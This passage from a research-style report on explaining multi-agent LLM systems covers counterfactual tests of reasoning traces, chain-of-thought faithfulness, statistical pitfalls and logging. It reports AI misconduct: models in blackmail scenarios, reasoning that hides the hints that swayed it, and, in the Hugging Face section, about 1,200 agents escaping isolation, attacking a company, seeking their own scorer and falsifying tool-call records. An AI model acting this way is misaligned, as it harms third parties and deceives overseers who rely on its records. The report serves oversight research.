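2. Restore the run to the point just after the passage. Run it forward several times without changes, because language models vary from run to run.
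3. Change the one claim and run the system forward the same number of times. Do the same with the passage removed, and again with a paraphrase that keeps its meaning.
4. Compare how often the predicted behaviour occurs in each version.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) gives a formal version for a single agent's reasoning. If q is the task and r₁, …, rₙ are the reasoning steps, the answer is a = f(q, r₁, …, rₙ). The experimenter replaces step rₖ with a step r′ₖ that contradicts it, and has the agent write all the later steps again:

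a* = f(q, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁, r′ₖ, r*ₖ₊₁, …, r*ₙ).

After the experimenter changes a claim, the agent has to rewrite the later steps because the old ones may repeat the original claim, and the agent could recover it from them.

The paraphrase is a control for sensitivity to wording. If an agent changes its action whenever its text is edited, a change after an altered claim means little. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) contains instructions that an investigator could adapt, including one for having a model reword a trace without losing any information and another for having it add a plausible but wrong next step. For messages, it is also worth sending one from an unrelated task. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), which audits messages in vector form, separates the effect of receiving any message from the effect of its particular content,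 and finds that similar overall results can come from quite different mixtures of the two.

A result is positive if behaviour follows the altered claim and stays the same under the paraphrase. This shows that the agent used the text's meaning, so the text is an intrinsic explanation of the later behaviour. It doesn't show that the text lists every influence, or that it correctly describes how the model came to write it. If behaviour changes but not in the predicted direction, the text affects behaviour, but we can't reliably tell how by reading it.

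Negative results are harder to interpret. The passage may not have influenced the agent, the same information may have reached the agent by another route, such as a tool output still in its context, or the edit itself may be at fault. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared hand-written edits with replacement sentences resampled from the model itself, in scenarios where the model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. The hand-written edits had effects close to zero, while resampled replacements reduced the rate of these actions by up to 100% for some targets. The models often ignored the hand-written sentences or quickly overwrote them. Testing only hand-written edits would have led to the wrong conclusion that the reasoning had no effect. Before calling a text irrelevant, it is best to repeat the test with replacements that the agent could plausibly have written, and to remove any other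 copies of the information.

### The test at step 3

To explain the orchestrator's approval, the engineer can restore the travel system to the moment after step 3 and send the orchestrator different versions of the message.

| Message to the orchestrator | Expected behaviour if it relies on the message |
|---|---|
| "$380, refundable" (original) | Approves the $380 fare |
| "A fare of $380 that can be refunded" (paraphrase) | Approves the $380 fare |
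| "$380, non-refundable" | Rejects the fare or asks for another search |
| "$395, refundable" | Approves the $395 fare |
| No message | Waits, asks again or opens the tool's output |

If the orchestrator behaves roughly as the right-hand column predicts, the message is an intrinsic explanation of the approval. If it approves whatever it receives, including "$380, non-refundable", its readiness to approve is the better explanation, because the wording of step 3 hardly mattered. The message could still be false in that case, but the engineer would need to fix something different. Using such reruns to assign responsibility takes further steps.

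None of these versions explains why the search agent combined the two fares. To find out, the engineer has to test whatever the search agent wrote before the message. Suppose its reasoning was "The $380 fare is refundable and under budget, so I'll report that one". The engineer could change this to "The $380 fare is non-refundable, but the $395 fare is refundable and under budget". If the agent then reports the $395 fare, its reasoning was guiding the report, and it had already made the mistake by the time it wrote the original sentence. If it still reports "$380, refundable", and a resampled replacement gives the same result, the reasoning probably didn't produce the message.

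*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) makes a related distinction between three ways communication can fail. The message format may be unable to carry the necessary information, the sender may not pick out the relevant evidence, or the receiver may misuse what it gets. Free text could have carried the right fare, and the orchestrator may have used the message as intended. On the facts of the example, the failure was in what the search agent selected and sent.

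### How much the text affects behaviour

Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment is close to an ideal version of the test because the correct action is always known. Their agent has to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a background job toggles a file's lock and reports which file it changed, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent has to work this out from the history, which stays in its prompt throughout.

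Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked file. With reasoning, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much earlier text the prompt retained. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

These figures alone don't show that the content of the reasoning matters, since writing more text also gives a model more computation before it acts. So Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the reasoning with an equal length of dots, with reasoning from another episode, and with an accurate table of every file's lock. None of these reproduced the benefit. They also gave the agent reasoning written for a history that differed in a single lock, and the agent acted on it even though its own history contradicted it. This is strong evidence that the content of the reasoning affects the agent's actions, but it also means that a false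 sentence in the reasoning can override correct evidence in the prompt.

Text from earlier turns had a weaker and sometimes harmful influence. In 75 test cases, a note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, and then an event locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases, compared with 10 when the experimenters removed the notes. Fresh reasoning reduced the 31 cases to 21. An orchestrator reading another agent's outdated message may behave similarly, though these experiments involved one agent at a time. The models were also small, and larger ones might be better at noticing outdated notes.

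Okcu and colleagues got similar results when they inserted the opening part of the reasoning from one decision into another and forced the model to choose a move at once. The choice followed the inserted reasoning. But they also found that much of a typical trace comes after the decision. When they forced a choice at many points along each trace, the model's preferred move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through. In 753 decisions the trace contained an explicit statement of commitment, and in 99.87% of those the preference had settled before the statement, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words).

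*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites another measurement in which individual steps stop influencing the answer 70–85% of the way through the reasoning. That point probably depends on the model and the task. An investigator should test early and late passages separately, because a sentence such as "I'll therefore report the $380 fare" looks like the decision but may come long after the decision was made.

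### What the text leaves out

A trace can influence an action and still omit something important. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news summary of the study, they gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but the models often didn't mention them in their reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that models disclosed the hints only 1–20% of the time.

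This experiment measures whether the trace omits something that influenced the answer, while altering the text measures whether the answer depends on the trace. A model may take its answer from a hint, write out steps towards that answer without mentioning the hint, and then depend on those steps. Its trace would fail Chen and colleagues' test but pass the alteration test. Knowing that the answer depends on the trace may be enough for someone who wants to know why the orchestrator approved a fare. An auditor looking for an improper influence, such as a commission from an airline, needs to know whether the trace leaves anything out.

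Newer measurements vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that Young (2026) evaluated 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did. The paper also cites evidence that rewarding a model only for correct answers, a common training method, lowered faithfulness by 10–14 points without reducing accuracy. That is plausible, since such a reward doesn't depend on whether the model's account is honest. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, so we can't assume that this problem goes away as models become more capable.

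Most of these results come from single models answering questions. *TriEx*, presented at ACL in July 2026, studied six language models playing no-limit Texas Hold'em against each other and five simple programs with fixed strategies. Before each action, an agent wrote a short rationale and filled in a structured record of its decision. It also kept numerical profiles of its opponents' traits, such as aggressiveness and risk tolerance. Another language model and a rule-based checker then compared the agent's statements with its action and facts from the game, such as its estimated chance of winning.

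Across 2,427 decisions, the model auditor classed 43% of the explanations as rationalized, meaning that they contained contradictions or implausible justifications, or left out beliefs relevant to the decision. The rule-based checker classed 21% as rationalized. The auditor's rate was 31% before any shared cards were dealt, 61% after the first three, and about 65% for the rest of the hand. It was 77% for actions that the researchers classed as high-risk and 38% for other actions.

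These percentages measure consistency, not whether the stated reasoning caused the action. If an agent overestimates its odds, reports that estimate and bets on it, its explanation would contradict the game's own estimate. The auditor might then call the explanation rationalized, even though the bad reasoning produced the bet. A sensible explanation could also pass even though it played no part in the action. The rule-based checker flagged all 278 high-risk actions, which suggests that its rules partly detect risky play instead of poor explanations. I therefore wouldn't read the 43% as the share of false explanations, but the sharp rise after the first shared cards is harder to dismiss.

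*TriEx* tests whether opponent profiles causally affect play. It changed one trait score p, which lies between 0 and 1, to p′ = σ(logit(p) + δ), where σ is the inverse of the logit, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. With δ = 2.5, a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.92. Each condition was run 50 times per model. Changing the aggressiveness score altered the action in 26% of cases, and 89% of those changes were in the expected direction. For risk tolerance, the figures were 27% and 88%. The profiles therefore have a stronger claim to being intrinsic explanations than the rationales do, because changing them has been shown to change play. They are still only one influence among several, since roughly three-quarters of the actions stayed the same.

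Manuvinakurike and colleagues studied reasoning in a working pipeline of agents, each with its own language model, that guides technicians through assembling and taking apart toy vehicles. They compared three ordinary models with three versions trained through DeepSeek's distillation to write out their reasoning. Human reviewers and a GPT-4o judge scored both the reasoning and the answers, rating answers −1 (dangerous), 0 (wrong), 0.5 (partly right) or 1 (right). The reasoning versions gave significantly worse answers. Reasoning scores correlated only weakly with answer scores, and much of the reasoning was incomplete whether the answer was right or wrong.

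In one case, a user asked what a toy truck's dump box was connected to. The reasoning began with the toy but shifted to real machinery, ending with a motor and a clutch that the toy doesn't have, and the answer repeated the error. A reader can see where the reasoning went wrong but not why. The researchers suggest that the model fell back on familiar facts about trucks, or that the retrieval agent had trouble fitting the assembly guide into the context. If the second is right, the cause was outside the model that wrote the reasoning, and reading its trace could not have confirmed it.

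This is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it may seem. A weak correlation between two quality scores doesn't show that the answers were independent of the reasoning, and in the dump-box case the answer closely matches the reasoning. The judge's agreement with human reviewers was also modest (a kappa of 0.48 on general questions and 0.28 on assembly tasks). Manuvinakurike and colleagues do make a good case for a separate problem, that reasoning traces often fail to help the user. For example, several paragraphs about clutches are little help to a technician who wants to remove a wheel, whether or not they faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

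### Building systems that people can read

If self-reports are this unreliable, one response is to rely on them less and make more of the system readable from the start. Zhu and colleagues argue for this partly because explanations of separate components are hard to combine afterwards. An image model may yield a map of important pixels, a language model a set of attention weights, and a tool a log of its actions, which have no common unit. Errors can also go unnoticed for several steps. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a perception error at one step limits the agent's reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool two steps after that, and causes a visible failure only at the seventh step.

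Typed messages are one way to build in readability. Their fields are fixed and each accepts only a permitted kind of value, so software can check a message before anyone acts on it. This is useful because errors in free text often don't stop the system. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that a communication fault can alter the information in a message but leave the message processable, and later agents then work from the altered version. If the program executes an explicit plan, people can read the plan to see what will happen next instead of relying on an agent's description. Rule-based routing replaces a model's choice of the next step with code.

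The details of the format matter. If the search agent had to fill in a price field with a number and a refund field with "yes" or "no", it could still have entered 380 and "yes", because both values have the right type. It would be better for the agent to send only a fare's identifier and for the program to copy the price and conditions from the tool's output. The agent could then choose the wrong fare but couldn't invent one. A routing rule could also send any non-refundable fare back to the search agent when the user has asked for a refundable one.

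This design has drawbacks. Someone has to decide in advance which fields matter, and a yes-or-no refund field can't record that a fare is refundable minus a $50 fee. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* counts messages that discard essential information as one cause of poor joint decisions, and a strict format can create that problem. Fixed routes also work badly on unanticipated tasks, and companies often want agents precisely to handle such tasks. Engineers have to update the rules whenever a tool changes its output. These drawbacks seem acceptable for irreversible actions such as purchases, but they are harder to justify for open-ended research, where a restrictive plan could prevent the agents from following up an unexpected result.

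I think critics of intrinsic design can rightly object that readable structure leaves the choices inside it unexplained, but this objection understates what structure can do. In *TriEx*, agents filled in a structured record at every decision, and the auditor still found many of their explanations inadequate. With fare identifiers and the routing rule, though, the system couldn't approve a nonexistent fare, so nobody would need to explain how that happened. If the search agent sent the identifier of the $380 fare, the program would show that the fare was non-refundable and the rule would send it back. An engineer could read this directly, but would still need a post hoc method to find out why the agent picked that fare over the $395 one.

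## Deciding whether an explanation is local or global

An explanation of why the search agent picked the $380 fare would count as local under almost any definition, because it covers one decision by one agent. Two other explanations of the same failure are harder to label because each is local in one sense and global in another. The false report at step 3 explains only one purchase but involves three agents. A habit of approving reports without checking them would explain many purchases but involve only two agents.

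### Occasions and parts

The label "local" or "global" is confusing because it combines two questions. One is whether the explanation holds for a single step, a whole run or many runs. The other is whether it covers one agent, a pair of agents or the whole system.

For a flu classifier, only the first question arises, because there is one model and every occasion is a single prediction. Rosenfeld and Richardson's definitions are about occasions, since they contrast all the outcomes in a set with one specific outcome. Writers on agents often mean parts of the system instead. Zhu and colleagues, for example, call traditional interpretability "local and model-centric" and agentic reasoning "global, system-centric". Chaduvula and colleagues use scope in a third way, for a range that runs from a single step to a full trajectory. By the older definition, even a full trajectory is one occasion,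 so an explanation of it would be local.

Woodgate and colleagues come closest to separating the two questions. Their scheme treats how much of the system an observer looks at separately from whether an interaction is one-off or continuing. A table of occasions against parts of the system has nine cells, and the fare example can supply an explanation for each.

| | One agent | A pair of agents | The whole system |
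|---|---|---|---|
| **One step** | The search agent wrote "refundable" at step 3 because it attached the second fare's conditions to the first fare's price | The orchestrator approved the fare at step 4 because the search agent's message called it refundable | The purchase at step 5 went through because the only agent that had seen the real conditions had no part in approving or paying |
| **One run** | The search agent received the right facts, misreported them and never returned to them | The search agent made a false report, and the orchestrator didn't open the tool's output | The false report led to an approval, then a purchase, then a false message to the user |
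| **Many runs** | The search agent tends to mix up fares when its tool returns more than one | The orchestrator approves whatever the search agent reports | The system buys wrong tickets because none of its steps compares a report with the tool's output |

Naming the cell ("one run, whole system") is clearer than calling an explanation local or global, and an investigator can tell from the cell what evidence to collect. Cells further right require records from more agents, and cells further down require records from more runs. The log of the failed booking supports some entries in the first two rows but none in the third, which are guesses until someone looks at other bookings.

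A claim in the bottom row can take many runs to support. Suppose the orchestrator skipped the check in all 20 independent runs the engineer read. An orchestrator that checks 14% of reports would still produce that result about one time in 20, so the runs don't establish that it never checks. Code is an exception. If a routing rule sends every report straight to booking, the engineer can read the rule once and know what happens in every run that uses it.

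The rows and columns aren't always easy to tell apart. If the search agent saves a note about an airline during one booking and reads it during another a week later, the two bookings are separate runs for the customers but stages of one process for the agent. The investigator has to decide where an occasion begins and ends, just as they have to set the system boundary.

### One episode and 1,200 agents

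Real systems can be far larger than the example with three agents and six steps. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files on it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains this one episode across all of those agents, so it belongs under one run and the whole system in the grid. The agreed scope excluded whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, which would have needed evidence from other occasions.

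Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did the work with a researcher from Redwood Research over six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading.

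An explanation of the whole system needs a check that the records cover all of it. The investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion. To check its coverage, they drew a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agents that wrote them. Of 15 messages about Hugging Face, they could trace only three (a more detailed search by OpenAI later traced six). OpenAI then supplied a larger set, selected with a simple search for contact with the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93. For another six, they found an agent that probably wrote the message or the script behind it.

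The larger set filled gaps in the explanation and also changed it. The investigators used it to discover that some agents had falsified the recorded results of their own tool calls. At least 96 transcripts contained clear evidence of this, according to a later count. The cases the investigators noticed were small tests, but an investigator who treats a transcript as a plain record of what happened would have misread those passages.

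To establish what the agents did, the investigators had the model search all the transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour. One search was for attacks on Hugging Face, another for agents helping others with no clear benefit to their own task, and another for attempts to warn a human. The model flagged relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote summaries. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack comes from the search for attacks on Hugging Face.

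To study motive, the investigators had analysis agents tag the reasons expressed by each of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several tags. Of the 100, 97 were tagged as seeking access to the automated scorer that would mark their task, or information about it, and 89 as seeking a solution or other agents' records. Another 25 tags were for a direct assignment or a division of labour, and 21 were for a wish to help other agents or the group. When the analysis agents picked one main motive for each agent, it was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

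The evidence about motive is weaker than the evidence about behaviour. The tags summarise self-reports, which can leave out what drove an action. They also cover only agents that joined at the peak, and the investigators didn't have time to check them in detail. In other parts of the work, the investigators caught analysis agents missing large amounts of data and inventing differences between datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. METR discloses all of this, and its main conclusion is only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" an interest in how the scorer worked.

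The 97 cases also aren't independent evidence, because the agents shared the message board. OpenAI launched them as separate runs, and if they had stayed separate, their transcripts would have supported a claim about many runs of one kind of agent. The board made them closer to a single run, since one persuasive post about the scorer could have given dozens of agents the same reason. The figure describes how common a stated motive was in this episode, and it would be a mistake to expect 97% of similar agents to show it next time.

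### Many runs of a single agent

The experiment by Chaduvula and colleagues belongs in a different cell, the one for many runs and one agent. It is one of the few to compare the older explanation methods with methods based on traces.

The study began with a static baseline of two classifiers, a logistic regression on word frequencies and a small neural network, which sorted online job advertisements into IT and non-IT jobs. It then altered the inputs and measured how well the ranking of important words held up, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The regression scored 0.86 and the network 0.61. The explanations looked sensible, with "software" pushing predictions towards IT and "accounting" pushing them away. However, the scores measure consistency rather than faithfulness, because a stable ranking can still be wrong.

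The agent half of the experiment used two benchmarks. An agent running on o4-mini attempted 50 customer-service tasks from TAU-bench Airline, such as rebooking and cancelling flights. A browser agent running on GPT-4.1 attempted 33 tasks from AssistantBench, which require searching the web. A GPT-5 judge read each trace once and marked it against a rubric of six behavioural rules, without being told whether the run had succeeded. An agent violates the "state tracking consistency" rule, for example, when it loses track of the facts of the task.

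The table gives the results for TAU-bench Airline. The percentages and SHAP values come from the paper, while the counts in brackets are this report's reconstruction.

| Rule violated | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs | Success rate with a violation | Success rate without | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking consistency | 52.6% (10 of 19) | 19.4% (6 of 31) | 37.5% | 73.5% | 0.422 |
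| Intent alignment | 63.2% (12 of 19) | 41.9% (13 of 31) | 52.0% | 72.0% | 0.473 |
| Plan adherence | 21.1% (4 of 19) | 12.9% (4 of 31) | 50.0% | 64.3% | 0.090 |
| Error awareness and recovery | 68.4% (13 of 19) | 67.7% (21 of 31) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 0.115 |
| Tool choice accuracy | 26.3% (5 of 19) | 29.0% (9 of 31) | 64.3% | 61.1% | 0.122 |
| Tool correctness | 31.6% (6 of 19) | 45.2% (14 of 31) | 70.0% | 56.7% | 0.415 |

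State tracking violations stand out because they were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with such a violation succeeded about half as often as runs without one. The paper's abstract gives both figures, the second as a 49% reduction in the probability of success, but both are calculated from the same four counts, so the second adds no evidence to the first. "Reduces" is also too strong a word for an association, and the paper acknowledges that its method supports mainly correlational conclusions.

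For the last column, the researchers turned each run into six yes-or-no values, one for each rule, and trained a logistic regression to predict success from them. They used SHAP to measure how much each rule contributed to the predictions. Intent alignment contributed most, followed by state tracking and tool correctness. They conclude that SHAP can produce a sensible ranking across runs but can't find where a particular run went wrong.

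The set-up guarantees that conclusion, because the six values contain no information about steps and no method could recover a step from them. The experiment doesn't test SHAP on an individual decision, such as the search agent's choice of the word "refundable". It also doesn't test whether the judge finds the right step, because the reported results are all rates across runs and the researchers had no independent list of faulty steps to compare with the judge's findings. The claim that the rubric "consistently localizes" breakdowns may be correct, but these results don't establish it.

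The SHAP ranking is also less informative than it looks, because it depends partly on how often each rule was violated. In a logistic regression, a yes-or-no feature such as a rule violation has a mean absolute SHAP value of 2|β|p(1 − p) on the log-odds scale, where β is the rule's coefficient and p is the fraction of runs that violate it. For a given coefficient, a rule therefore scores highest when half the runs violate it. Judging by the counts in the table, 25 of the 50 runs violated intent alignment and 16 violated state tracking. If SHAP's baseline was the average of all 50 runs, the SHAP values imply coefficients of about 0.95 and 0.97 in size. State tracking would then have the slightly stronger effect in the model, and intent alignment would rank first only because its violations were more common.

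### How firm the state-tracking result is

The percentages in the table don't match the paper's own summary of the runs. All twelve fit 19 failures and 31 successes exactly, but the summary lists 22 failures and 28 successes, which can't produce 52.6% or 19.4%. The table seems to count three runs as successes that the summary counts as failures, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The following tests are this report's own. The state-tracking rule was violated in 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, for which Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.027. That is the probability of a result at least this unlikely if violations had nothing to do with failure. But state tracking stands out because it had the largest difference of six rules, and testing six rules makes it more likely that at least one will show a large difference by chance. Multiplying by six, the simplest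 correction, raises the p-value to about 0.16. This correction is somewhat strict, but the result is at best suggestive.

The three disputed runs could strengthen or weaken this result. Suppose they were failures, as the summary of runs implies. If none of them had a state-tracking violation, the comparison becomes 10 of 22 against 6 of 28, and the uncorrected p-value rises to about 0.13. If all three had one, the comparison becomes 13 of 22 against 3 of 28, and the uncorrected p-value falls to about 0.0005. Anyone relying on this result should first find out what happened in those runs.

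The AssistantBench results are much weaker. Only two of the 33 runs succeeded (6.1%, although the paper reports 17.39% beside the same counts). The judge found a poor choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. The paper reports the ratio between the two as infinite and calls such violations "hard blockers". It says the same of failures to follow a plan, based on a single run. But if the judge had marked 15 of the 33 runs at random for poor tool choice, both successes would have gone unmarked about 29% of the time.

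Chaduvula and colleagues also contrast the benchmarks, describing airline failures as slow, with small inconsistencies building up, and web failures as fast, with one wrong choice ending the run. But the benchmarks used different models as well as different tasks, so either could explain the difference. A stronger study would run the same model on both benchmarks, repeat every task several times and have a second judge mark the traces.

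I would still use the rubric for debugging. If a judge reports that an agent lost track of a fare's conditions, an engineer can check the trace. But a collection of such reports is weak support for a general claim about why agents fail.

### A warning that seems to cause failure

More runs wouldn't remove every problem with that step. A summary can be accurate for the whole collection and still lead to the wrong conclusion if it leaves out a difference between the runs.

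Suppose the travel company lets the search agent attach a warning to its report, such as "these conditions may have changed". After 200 runs, the company compares the runs that had a warning with those that didn't. The numbers here are invented.

| | Runs with a warning | Runs without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 9 of 10 succeeded (90%) | 72 of 90 succeeded (80%) |
| Hard tasks | 36 of 90 succeeded (40%) | 3 of 10 succeeded (30%) |
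| All tasks | 45 of 100 succeeded (45%) | 75 of 100 succeeded (75%) |

Runs with a warning did better than runs without one on both easy and hard tasks. They look worse overall because the search agent mostly gives warnings on hard tasks, which usually fail anyway. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A manager who saw only the bottom line might guess that warnings confuse the orchestrator and have the engineer remove them.

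SHAP wouldn't protect the company from this mistake. A logistic regression trained only on whether each run had a warning would associate warnings with lower odds of success, and SHAP would report that association accurately. If the regression also included the difficulty of each task, the sign of the association would reverse. Both explanations would describe their regressions correctly, but only the second would help someone decide whether to keep the warnings.

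Separating the runs by difficulty is right here because a task's difficulty is fixed before the search agent writes anything. It would be wrong to separate them by something the warning affects, such as the number of extra searches. If a warning helps by prompting another search, comparing only runs with the same number of searches would hide that benefit. An engineer therefore needs some idea of what causes what before choosing how to divide the runs.

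Even then, the table doesn't prove that warnings help. Two of its four groups contain only ten runs, and a ten-point difference between groups of that size could easily be due to chance. The company could find out by switching warnings on and off at random for both kinds of task.

The state-tracking result is open to the same objection. Airline tasks with more passengers, flights and steps give an agent more chances to lose track of something and more chances to fail for unrelated reasons, so state-tracking errors and failure would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Difficulty might also explain why violations of tool correctness were more common in successful runs. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these agents were attempting more complex tool interactions and could recover from minor errors. That is possible, but the difference between 14 of 31 successful runs and 6 of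 19 failed ones could also be noise. Repeating each task and comparing its successful attempts with its failed ones would largely remove the effect of difficulty.

### Whether explanations of the parts add up

The error in the warning example comes from generalizing from single runs to many. A similar error can occur when generalizing from single agents to the whole system. Zhu and colleagues argue that it always will, because some failures of agentic systems are emergent, meaning that explanations of the individual components, even when combined, don't account for them.

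They accept that heat maps and similar older methods work well on a single component, such as an image model, but they object to combining the results. Two of their reasons came up earlier. The explanations have no common unit, and an error can pass through several steps before it causes a visible failure. The third is that when a system serves many users at once and their requests overlap, a failure can leave thousands of component explanations. An investigator may not know which request failed or whether the cause was a bad decision or a shortage of computing resources.

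They also argue that SHAP can't divide responsibility among components. SHAP needs a result for every group of components, which means 2ⁿ groups for n components, and in a pipeline most of those groups can't function. The fare system has three agents and therefore eight groups, but only the full team can complete a booking. If that group scores 1 and the others score 0, each agent's Shapley value is one third. The calculation is valid, but the values would be the same whichever agent had made the mistake.

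This is a good argument against removing agents, but a weaker one against the Shapley value. Zhu and colleagues object that the contributions of components multiply instead of adding up, but the Shapley value doesn't require them to add up. It divides whatever each group achieves, including a result that needs every agent. An engineer could also replace each agent with a more careful version instead of removing it, so that all eight groups could book a ticket.

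Zhu and colleagues' reasons for doubting that explanations can be combined also seem less decisive than they suggest. An engineer can't compare a heat map with a tool log directly, but can use the outcome as a common unit by estimating how much changing the pixels or the tool's output would change the chance of buying the wrong ticket. Giving each request its own identifier, and recording it on every message and tool call, would solve much of the problem with overlapping users. These measures take work, but they are ordinary engineering, whereas Zhu and colleagues describe a more fundamental mismatch.

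A weaker version of their claim is much easier to defend. Explanations of agents studied in isolation can't be combined into an explanation of the whole system, because they leave out what the agents pass to each other. Woodgate and colleagues similarly note that system-level behaviour cannot always be inferred from individual agents. They discuss earlier research in which agents that knew who belonged to their "tribe" tended to cooperate with members and defect against outsiders. Each choice is easy to explain, but seeing that the population has divided requires looking at all the choices together.

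The Hugging Face investigation includes a few group-level measures. One agent acted as coordinator, and METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received an assignment that originated with the coordinator, sometimes through intermediaries. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. This share is still useful to measure because an agent acting on a third-hand instruction may have no record of where the instruction began. The investigators had to link the transcripts through the messages that agents wrote and read.

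The investigators measured influence as well as volume. A model scored each reading of a message from 1 to 5 according to how much it changed what the reader did next, and they squared the scores, so that a 5 counted 25 times as much as a 1. This is better than counting messages, because most messages may change nothing. But the model inferred the changes from transcripts, and nobody reran an agent without the message to see what it would have done.

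These measures support the weaker claim, because linking the 1,200 transcripts revealed the coordinator's reach, which reading them separately would have missed. The measures don't show that the group's behaviour was irreducible, since the individual transcripts and the links between them seem to explain a good deal of it. METR also judges that the group reached milestones that similar agents probably couldn't have reached alone, but it admits that the difficulty of those milestones is hard to know without further experiments. The natural comparison would be with the same number of agents working without a message board, but the investigators couldn't run it on the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

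In a smaller system, an engineer can test the stronger claim directly by predicting the behaviour of the whole from its parts. Suppose the search agent, tested alone on realistic requests, makes a false report 5% of the time. The orchestrator approves 90% of the false reports the engineer sends it, and the booking agent buys everything the orchestrator approves. If the agents behave the same way together as they do alone, the full system should buy a wrong ticket in 0.05 × 0.9 × 1 = 4.5% of runs, or about nine in 200.

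If the engineer runs the system 200 times and finds about nine wrong tickets, the explanations of the separate agents are probably enough. If there are 24, those explanations are missing something. For instance, the orchestrator might be asking the search agent for a cheaper fare after each rejection, and the search agent might make more mistakes under repeated requests than it did when tested alone. Testing each agent once on a first request would never reveal this, because the mistakes depend on how the two agents interact. The engineer could then add repeated requests to the search agent's test and calculate a new prediction. Only a gap between predicted and observed errors that remained after every such addition would support the view that the whole can't be explained by its parts. To find what to add, the engineer would have to examine the individual runs that went wrong.

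## Explaining a single run from its record

A local, post hoc explanation of a failed run is safer when it is built from small claims, each with a pointer to the place in the log that supports it. The log is often too long for anyone to read. If an engineer pastes it into a language model and asks what happened, the answer will usually sound reasonable, but the engineer still has to check it against the whole log.

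### What the log has to contain

An explanation built from a log can include only what was recorded. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists what was stored for TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three agentic systems. The first four rows of the table below come from that list.

| What to record | In the fare example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
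| Each agent's full input, with step number and agent name | Everything in the orchestrator's prompt at step 4 | Nobody can tell what the orchestrator knew when it approved the fare |
| Each agent's output | "$380, refundable" | The false report disappears |
| Each tool call, with its arguments, result and status | The two fares that the tool returned at step 2 | A false report looks the same as a faulty tool |
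| The agents' prompts, tools and code | Any instruction to check reports before approving | A missing instruction looks the same as an ignored one |
| Each change to stored memory | A note about the airline's refund rules, saved last week | Nobody can tell whether the note was wrong from the start or became wrong later |

Many logs leave out the agents' inputs. The orchestrator never had the tool's output in its prompt, but a reader can't tell this from a log of outputs alone. The log would look the same if the software had copied both fares into the prompt and the orchestrator had failed to use them. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failures in an older benchmark that stores only outputs, and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer couldn't reliably work out what went wrong.

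They captured the inputs without changing any agents. A small program sat between the agents and the language model, passed on every request, and saved it with its settings and the model's response. This also works with a rented model. It doesn't capture what happens to a fact inside a memory system, which is why the last row is included. *MemTrace* (2026), which traces errors in such systems, had to add logging to the memory software itself.

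### Turning the log into a report

In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) turn a log like this into a step-by-step report and then into a short narrative for ordinary users.

Log formats differ between systems, so the procedure first converts every log into a common format, a sequence of steps that each contain an action and its observations. It classifies each observation as a user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response. Tool inputs and outputs have separate types because the agent writes the input and the environment returns the output.

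A language model then splits the user's goal into requirements that someone could check one at a time, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose it splits the travel request into "find a fare under $400" and "find a refundable fare". The tool's output at step 2 satisfies both, because both fares are under $400 and the $395 fare is refundable, so the report would show no mistake. It would show the search agent's mistake only if the requirement were about one particular fare, such as "the fare that the system chooses is refundable".

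Next, the model goes through the steps and proposes claims that the agent now treats a requirement as settled or that an observation supports it. Every claim must point to a specific action or observation. Ordinary code checks these pointers and discards any that lead nowhere or to the wrong type of entry. An optional second check tests whether the cited text implies the requirement. A requirement with no valid pointer stays open.

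In the fare example, the claim that the search agent treated refundability as settled would point to the agent's message at step 3. A claim that the tool had confirmed that the $380 fare was refundable would have to point to the tool's output at step 2, which lists that fare as non-refundable, so the further check should reject that claim.

### Comparing behaviour with evidence

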